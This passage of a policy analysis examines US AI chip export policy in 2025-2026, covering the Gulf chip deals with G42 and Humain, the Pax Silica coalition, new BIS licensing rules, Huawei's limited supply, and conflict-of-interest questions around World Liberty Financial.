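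The text also contains no commitment on democracy, human rights, surveillance or the military use of AI. The signatories called for "trustworthy" AI systems without defining the word. A government could therefore keep every promise while using American chips to monitor its critics. Amodei's 2026 coalition would have excluded such a government until it changed its conduct.

A second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has more signatories and deals more directly with how governments should treat AI. Thirty-five countries signed it in 2026, many of them at the Pax Silica summit in June. They supported "pro-innovation" regulation, more cross-border investment and wider access to compute. The only political value they named was the rule of law, which they listed with entrepreneurship and innovation. They did not commit to testing advanced models or limiting dangerous uses.

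Even the core partners disagree on this point. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that at an international AI meeting in 2026, the American representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, while the European Commission's representative wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

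Pax Silica moved closer to denying technology to adversaries in November 2026. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration and promised to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. They agreed on what needed protection and planned five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Combs' *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Five of the nine had been in Tier 2, and none is an EU member. The declaration is not binding either, so its value will depend on whether the signatories change their laws or prosecute smugglers.

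Bean defended Pax Silica but noted complaints that it was unfocused, centred on the United States, and left out Canada and Mexico. A dispute in the Philippines, which agreed to host a large industrial zone under the initiative, illustrates the complaint about American dominance. In May 2026, the Philippine official responsible for the land said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he had wanted legal certainty for investors. Manila kept its own law in force and stayed in the group.

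### A new licence requirement for Singapore

Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, BIS filed the rule that added Singapore to the countries where buyers need a licence for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster described an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States but none for members of Pax Silica.

BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason, and the two decisions are compatible if the Pax Silica declaration is a promise to solve that problem. But membership evidently did not persuade BIS that Singapore's existing checks were good enough. The UAE, which joined a month after Singapore, had by then obtained licence-free access for its government and for named companies. Pax Silica membership therefore does not bring easier access to chips in the way that a place in Tier 1 did.

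The November rule also affects data centres in allied countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, whether at one site or across linked sites. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre in Tokyo or Frankfurt with a large Chinese customer faces the same test as one in Singapore. This requirement strengthens the coalition's effort to deny compute to China, but the United States imposed it unilaterally through its own regulations.

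Helberg had presented Pax Silica as a rejection of "weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. He probably had China in mind. Members that rely on American chips could reasonably apply the phrase to Washington too, since BIS warned in November that it might restrict trade with countries that tolerated evasion.

### Huawei as the alternative supplier

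Supporters of the Gulf deals argued that if the US refused to sell them chips, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would turn to Huawei. That could happen only if Huawei had enough chips to export and Gulf buyers were willing to take them.

There appears to be no reliable public figure for Huawei's exports of AI chips, but its total output sets an upper limit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it roughly 12,500 TPP. Huawei's whole output for the year would then have come to:

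200,000 × 12,500 = 2.5 billion TPP

The two licences the United States gave G42 and Humain in November 2025 covered 2.1 billion TPP each, or 4.2 billion together. The comparison with Huawei's output favours the American chips because part of their score comes from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the licences covered 2.8 billion TPP, still more than Huawei could make. Kessler was defending American policy and had no reason to exaggerate Huawei's strength, but Huawei could have had enough chips for both China and the Gulf only if his figure was far too low.

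The position was similar in 2026, when IFP had estimated that Chinese production of AI chips would be 1–2% of American production. Manufacturers were on course to sell roughly 33 million H100 equivalents worldwide that year, and 1–2% of that is about 330,000 to 660,000. Stargate UAE's first two buildings need 253,000, or about 38% to 77% of China's output. Chinese developers were already short of chips, so Beijing would have had to hold back its own AI companies to equip one site in Abu Dhabi.

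Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering its older Ascend 910B chips in the low thousands. It had not completed a deal by then. Three thousand of these chips would have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of at most about 20 million, less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import in a year without a licence.

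The Gulf buyers' conduct also counts against the claim. They had needed licences for advanced American chips since November 2023, and G42 did not get one for itself until two years later. During that time it removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese holdings. No large purchase of Huawei AI chips by G42 or Humain has become public. Both companies may have waited because they expected Washington to approve their orders eventually, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done after a permanent refusal.

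In Europe, Polish industry experts similarly feared that the January 2025 limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Poland lobbied Washington instead. But its case is a weak test of that fear, because its limit was more than ten times what it expected to use in 2025 and never took effect.

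Chinese companies were stronger competitors in other technology. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and telecommunications companies in both Gulf states used its equipment in parts of their 5G networks. G42 removed Huawei equipment only from its own systems, not from the UAE's telephone networks. No public inventory shows how much Chinese equipment remains in either country, or whether any of it connects to the new data centres.

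The Huawei argument is therefore weak for the large campuses of 2025 and 2026, but stronger for networks, cloud services and small clusters. It may become stronger over time. Chavez warned that China was advancing quickly in AI chips and that the United States had limited time to form strong partnerships. But if Huawei could not have supplied the Gulf in May 2025, the American negotiators had more bargaining power than the argument implies, and could have asked for stricter terms with little risk of losing the buyers.

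### American chips for China

In January 2026, BIS moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory speed, including Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, but not the Blackwell chips licensed for the Gulf. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and their shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of their shipments of it to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must screen their remote users. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of permission to install H200s in Shanghai than in Abu Dhabi. There is little public evidence of how allied governments reacted.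 In June 2026, some Dutch officials and industry representatives worried that further limits on exports to China would hurt ASML, which makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. An ally in that position could fairly ask why it should give up Chinese sales while Nvidia regained some, but no government is known to have changed its own controls because of the January rule.

### Tariffs and war

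Governments had other reasons to please Washington in these years. The European Parliament debated the chip limits and American tariff threats on the same day, 11 February 2025, according to its *EP TODAY, Tuesday, 11 February*. When the EU promised to buy $40 billion of chips that summer, it was also trying to avoid the 30% tariff. The promise may reflect confidence in American technology, but the EU might have promised to buy aircraft or natural gas instead if American negotiators had cared more about those.

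Trade also complicates the cases of Switzerland and India. Both escaped the chip limits in May 2025, but in August the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods and raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%. India joined Pax Silica six months later, but Switzerland has not. Each government had a much larger economic dispute with Washington to settle, so neither decision is good evidence of its view of American chip policy.

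The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, had a similar effect. Fifteen of Pax Silica's 25 signatories joined after it started, and the fighting may have made secure supplies of energy and materials seem more urgent. BIS cited the UAE's role in the war as a reason for improving the country's export status that July.

Qatar is roughly comparable to the UAE, since both are rich Gulf monarchies that host American forces. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration two days before the UAE, becoming the eighth country in the group, according to MeriTalk. Yet it does not appear to have received a similar exemption for advanced chips, so membership alone was evidently not enough to get one. The UAE's part in the war may have made the difference, but the UAE had also promised more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and had spent years negotiating over G42. Comparing only two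 countries cannot separate these possible causes.

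## How supporters and critics judged the change

Nearly everyone who argued publicly about the Gulf deals had a stake in the debate. The New York Times reported in a September 2025 investigation, which appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*, that David Sacks negotiated much of the UAE agreement while still working at Craft Ventures, an investment firm whose early backers included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The White House had given Sacks an ethics waiver because AI made up less than 2% of his investments, and it said he had no financial interest in the deal. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, former Biden officials were defending their own decisions, and congressional Democrats were criticising a president of the other party. Think-tank analysts had less at stake, but they had not seen the full terms.

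People with a stake in the policy can still be right. Outsiders can check some of their claims, such as Huawei's output or the date of a licence, but others are predictions about how a government will behave years from now. The number of critics is weak evidence by itself. Nine current and former officials shared their worries with the New York Times in May 2025, in an article that the Oman Observer also ran as *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* (2025), but reporters had sought them out, so they were not a representative sample of the government.

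### Resentment of the tiers

When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Seven Republican senators had urged the department to withdraw the rule a month earlier. Axios reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies had also fought the rule, arguing that it would stifle innovation and economic growth. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that Tier 2 countries would look to China if they could not count on getting enough American chips.

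The protests from Poland and the European Commission confirm that the resentment was real, but they support a narrower change than the one the administration made. The administration could have moved Poland up a tier, or abolished the tiers and kept the security conditions for very large data centres. The complaint has little to do with the Gulf deals, because Gulf buyers had needed licences since 2023 and still needed them after May 2025. In November 2026, the administration itself singled out countries when BIS named Singapore and Brazil among five with a higher risk of diversion, which is arguably a harsher judgment than an unexplained place in Tier 2.

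### American technology as a source of influence

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who negotiated the Gulf deals alongside Sacks, said, "We want American AI to spread." Sacks told a conference in Saudi Arabia that the United States needed its friends to want to build on American technology. On a podcast the same month, he asked whether the Gulf states should be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." On this view, a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips will also buy American software and cloud services, and its money will pay for the next generation of American products instead of Chinese ones. Sacks argued in meetings that chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited, with appropriate safeguards.

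According to Oman Observer, Gulf negotiators told the Americans that data centres in the region would bring US companies new customers, and promised guarantees that would let Washington account for the chips' location and use. A G42 spokesman later told the New York Times that the company was committed to safeguards and auditing.

Sacks assumes that China could have supplied the chips instead, which is doubtful for the campuses planned in 2025 because Huawei's output was limited. His argument is harder to test for later years. If Chinese production grows quickly, buyers who have built around American chips may be less likely to switch, which would make the deals look wiser than they do on the evidence of 2025 and 2026.

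It is also unclear how much influence market share brings. Chavez, who previously worked on public policy at Google and Microsoft, was broadly sympathetic to the deals. He acknowledged that the partnerships were "not with democracies" but thought they could still promote democratic values if they built transparency and accountability into the infrastructure. As far as the public could tell, the deals did not meet those conditions in October 2025. Chavez found that Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42, and that neither Amazon nor Nvidia had disclosed one with Humain. A month later, Commerce attached security requirements to its licences that may have filled some of the gaps, but it did not publish them.

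In June 2025, Sacks responded to fears of smuggling by pointing out that advanced chips come in server racks about eight feet tall and weighing two tons, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. This would reveal missing hardware, but not remote use by Chinese customers.

### Gulf money and electricity

Supporters also argued that American AI companies needed more electricity than they could get at home. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the data centre company Vultr, told the New York Times in May 2025 that the most power available in the United States that year was about 50 MW, enough for 25,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The Gulf states had plenty of energy and could quickly build sites for 100,000 chips or more. OpenAI had recently limited a popular image feature because it lacked computing capacity.

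Jimmy Goodrich, the RAND adviser, called building in the Gulf "taking the easy way out". He wanted the United States to speed up permits and improve its grid. He compared data centres with flat screens, semiconductors and solar panels, which foreign governments had subsidised until much of the production moved abroad. The comparison fits the servers better than it fits chip design and model training. Low energy costs and state subsidies could make the Gulf the cheapest place to put servers, but the companies that design the chips and train the leading models remain American wherever the servers are.

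Events since then have supported Goodrich's view on speed. American developers have opened sites many times larger than 50 MW, while Stargate UAE had no confirmed capacity at the start of December 2026. Kardwell may still have been right about what a new customer could rent in 2025, because the companies behind the record-breaking American sites had planned them earlier. He also had a commercial interest in foreign sites, since his company operates data centres in many countries.

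### Computing power under autocratic governments

The Biden administration had already turned down much the same project, a 5 GW computing cluster that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, proposed for the UAE in 2024. Oman Observer cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Biden officials refused because they thought it would send jobs overseas and put vital national security infrastructure under foreign control. They also questioned whether an authoritarian government with strong Chinese ties should have such technology, and feared that large enough sales could eventually help the UAE overtake the United States in AI.

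Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, told the New York Times that he had warned Sheikh Tahnoon to choose between American and Chinese technology partners. The concern covered both G42's Chinese suppliers and the UAE's exercises with the Chinese military.

Some of Trump's own officials agreed with parts of this case, which makes it harder to dismiss as Democrats defending a Democratic rule. David Feith, senior director for technology on the National Security Council, pushed a plan to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. Trump dismissed him and five colleagues in April 2025, after meeting the right-wing activist Laura Loomer. She said her objection to Feith was partly about his father's politics and had nothing to do with chips. His departure removed an important opponent of the deal, and Sacks became a key figure in the negotiations.

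Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment asked why a government with an "America First" policy would want to move the infrastructure of a key future industry offshore. James Hewitt, the National Security Council's spokesman, responded to such criticism by saying that leading the world in AI and keeping advanced technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". Supporters could add that American companies were supposed to get four-fifths of the UAE's chips.

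That last claim can be checked in principle, and Epoch AI's view that G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE counts against it. The UAE's help in the war with Iran is better evidence for the supporters, since a government under attack could have kept its distance from Washington. But it is weaker evidence about the UAE's ties to China, with which it had no comparable quarrel. Just Security noted that much of the money the Gulf states planned to invest in the United States came from selling oil to China, so neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia could easily break off that relationship.

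### What the United States got in return

Critics inside the administration thought the United States was asking too little of the UAE in return for the chips. In early May 2025, American negotiators received the emailed proposal that raised the UAE's planned supply to 500,000 chips a year. According to the New York Times investigation, several senior officials tried to block the proposal or toughen its terms. They had hoped the UAE would promise in advance to cancel its military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Other negotiators complained that Sacks's enthusiasm had left them without the leverage to ask for such promises.

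Sacks replied that extra demands could scuttle the deal and that the two governments could work out security guarantees afterwards. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, told senior officials that it was vital to finish before the president's trip, two people familiar with the matter told the Times.

Later events partly support Sacks. The announcement did not release any chips, and G42 waited six months for its first licence. Just Security had suggested in 2025 that officials who lost the initial dispute might use the licensing process to slow the deals and add conditions. Washington could therefore still withhold chips after May, and the UAE made concrete investment plans before the first approvals. However, there is no public sign that the UAE ever made the promises about China's military that the dissenting officials wanted. Without the full agreement, outsiders cannot properly compare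 what the two sides gave up.

The criticism applies more clearly to the July 2026 rule, which let G42 import unlimited chips for nine months without a licence. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Commerce Department staff had warned against the decision. The April 2027 deadline preserves some pressure on G42, but only over future purchases, because the United States cannot easily recover chips that have already arrived.

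Supporters and critics also disagree about how long the deals will last. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock in November 2026 that Nvidia's relationship with the Gulf was "solid and institutional" because the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments. Just Security had doubted in 2025 that deals made so quickly could survive a change of party control in the White House and Congress.

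### Reactions in Congress

Republicans in Congress generally disliked the AI Diffusion Rule, but some also distrusted the Gulf chip deals that followed its withdrawal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned in May 2025 that making such deals before a replacement rule existed gave the Chinese Communist Party a weakness to exploit. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, raised a similar concern that week. Members of both parties backed the Chip Security Act, which addressed the fear that chips would be diverted without forbidding sales to the Gulf.

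In November 2026, Moolenaar called the remote-access rule an important step against loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His statement implies that the controls had been inadequate throughout the first eighteen months of the Gulf deals, though the same gap had existed under Biden. He and Schumer were both pressing Congress that month to write chip controls into law, which suggests that neither was content to rely on the administration's rules.

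Democrats increasingly combined complaints about the policy with complaints about the Trump family's finances. In a July 2026 letter described by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren criticised BIS for setting aside the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement and cited reports that the resulting loopholes might be letting advanced chips reach Beijing. The November rule addressed part of the policy complaint. Two senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the Commerce Secretary about conflicts of interest behind the UAE's improved export status, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Warren also asked for Senate hearings. As members of the minority, these Democrats could publish letters and reports but not call hearings themselves.

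### Mixed judgments and changes of position

Klon Kitchen, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, saw merit in both cases. He respected the aim of making American technology "the rails on which all AI runs" but feared that the United States might export AI development as it had exported much of its energy industry. Foreign policy often offered "only trade-offs", he told the New York Times. Joseph Hoefer, who handles AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, saw the deals as a shift from coordination among many countries towards transactional agreements with one country at a time, which prioritised short-term gains. The later growth of Pax Silica complicates his account, though its members did not negotiate chip access together.

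Elon Musk's position appears to have followed his company's prospects. He reportedly opposed the UAE deal in May 2025 because he thought it favoured OpenAI over his own company, xAI, not because he objected to putting large data centres in the Gulf. By July 2026 xAI had its partnership with Humain and licence-free access to chips in the UAE.

The administration itself moved back towards controls. In May 2025 it dismissed a worldwide licensing rule as bureaucratic. Eighteen months later it extended licensing to more countries and made data centre operators responsible for their Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster said the new rule came amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. The administration did not bring back tiers or national limits, and it left the UAE's new privileges in place.

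### OpenAI, Anthropic and Gulf investors

Two AI developers that had publicly argued that democracies should lead in AI had to decide whether to do business with Gulf governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world faced a choice between a democratic vision for AI and an authoritarian one. In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and adopt what it called "democratic AI", and the programme's first project was Stargate UAE.

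OpenAI defended the project as a partnership that was coordinated with the US government and came with Emirati investment in American infrastructure. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, had already bought shares in OpenAI in 2024 and was among the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture in the United States.

OpenAI's phrase makes sense if "democratic" describes the supplier, because an American company would control the models and could refuse to let anyone use them for repression. Chavez expected G42 to provide the buildings and American companies to run the AI systems. But OpenAI has published no contract terms that would stop the UAE from using the company's technology, or G42's spare chips, for surveillance, so outsiders can learn little from the label about how the UAE would use AI. OpenAI had also not signed a lease by September 2026, so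 its practical commitment to the site was weaker than its announcement suggested.

Anthropic had publicly supported the AI Diffusion Rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries. In 2024 it refused to let Saudi investors buy its shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, citing national security, although a company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought some of the shares. In July 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told employees in a memo that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

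Amodei acknowledged unhappily in the memo that accepting Gulf investment would probably enrich authoritarian leaders. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. The Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the forefront without some of that money. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. He expected critics to call the company hypocritical, but he considered large data centres in the Gulf a much greater danger than Gulf shareholders.

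The Qatar Investment Authority then joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX was one of the leading investors in the company's $30 billion round in February 2026. Less than a month before the February round, Amodei had published an essay warning about non-democratic governments with large data centres.

These positions are compatible. The government of Abu Dhabi could send police to seize chips from a data centre there, a power that a minority shareholder in Anthropic does not have. BIS's list of American companies with licence-free access in the UAE also omits Anthropic, which is consistent with a decision not to build there but could have other causes. Investors can still gain influence without formal control. Amodei recognised in the memo that the hope of future funding might make it harder to refuse Gulf requests. He planned to resist any such requests, but outsiders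 cannot easily check whether he has.

Anthropic's decision also gives some weight to the supporters' claim that American AI companies needed Gulf capital, because Amodei had strong reason to avoid the embarrassment of taking it. The decision shows how competition can weaken a coalition's standards from within, since a company that refuses the money may fall behind one that accepts it.

### The World Liberty Financial investments

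The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi raised another doubt about the deals. In September 2024, Trump, Witkoff and their sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoon, who was seeking chips for G42, was later connected to two large transactions with the company.

In the earlier transaction, a firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. The purchase was secret until January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal revealed it after reviewing company documents. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) reports that the buyer agreed to pay half the money at once, which would have sent as much as $187 million to the Trump family. World Liberty confirmed the sale.

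The later transaction was public. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital coin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, which means that each coin is supposed to remain worth one dollar. World Liberty keeps the dollars it receives for the coins and earns interest on them for as long as customers hold the coins. At 4% a year:

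$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million

About $30 million of that would go to the Trump family, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. World Liberty must repay holders who return their coins, so the $2 billion itself was not a gift.

| Date | World Liberty Financial | Chips for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule |
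| March 2025 | The company announces its stablecoin | Sheikh Tahnoon dines with Trump in Washington and seeks more chips |
| May 2025 | The company announces MGX's use of the stablecoin | The United States and the UAE announce the Abu Dhabi campus |
| November 2025 | | Commerce authorises chips for G42 |
| January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49% sale | |
| July 2026 | | BIS gives G42 licence-free access |

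Some people also held roles at both G42 and World Liberty. Fiacc Larkin, a G42 executive, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser in January 2025 while keeping his G42 job. Fortune (2026) found that his LinkedIn profile still listed him as an adviser a year later. Senate Banking Democrats wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the 49% sale.

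Witkoff's role is disputed. The New York Times, in the investigation republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, reported that he had advocated for the UAE's access to chips while his family's company was arranging the MGX transaction. Its reporters had read text messages in which a G42 executive praised Witkoff and described an effort to get his help with the Commerce Department. The White House denied that G42 had made such a request and said Witkoff was briefed on the chip talks but "did not participate". Participation matters because federal ethics rules bar officials from taking part in matters that could benefit their families. Witkoff's disclosure form showed that he still had a financial interest in World Liberty in August 2025. By February 2026, the White House counsel was saying that Witkoff had sold it, KEYT reported.

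World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any connection between the 49% sale and chip policy "100% false". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026), he said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the sale and that other private companies would not face such questions when raising money. The White House replied that Trump had no conflict of interest because his children managed the trust that held his assets, but Trump still benefits from that trust. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) reported that Trump denied knowing about the sale and said his family was handling the business. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins and chosen USD1 on commercial and legal grounds.

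The New York Times found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered the MGX transaction in return for chips. Its reporters did not yet know about the 49% sale, but later accounts have not documented such an offer either. Senate Democrats alleged only the "possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Their report lists ten government actions that benefited the UAE, including the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. The withdrawal also freed Poland and India from limits.

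The order of events fits several explanations. Sheikh Tahnoon had asked the Biden administration for a similar campus before he bought into World Liberty, so he already had reasons to want one. Sacks and Krishnan had a policy argument for the deal, and American technology companies were lobbying for it. But an investor can hope to buy goodwill without being promised a favour, and officials can favour the president's business partner without being told to. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen acknowledged that Trump might have made the same decision without the money. He said that outsiders could not know, and that many officials had opposed the decision.

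The conflict of interest matters for the coalition even if there was no quid pro quo. The public cannot see the UAE agreement, the conditions on G42's licence or the intelligence assessment of the company, so it must trust that officials judged them on their merits. Allied governments that have seen no more than the public must do the same. A payment to the president's family from the chairman of the company under review makes that trust harder to justify.

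In October 2026, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued over the Emirati transactions. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the shareholder accuses Trump of profiting in violation of the Constitution. The plaintiff has a commercial interest in the outcome, and World Liberty says it follows all US laws. *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest in late November. If the case goes far enough, it may produce better evidence, because the parties may have to hand over internal messages and testify under oath.
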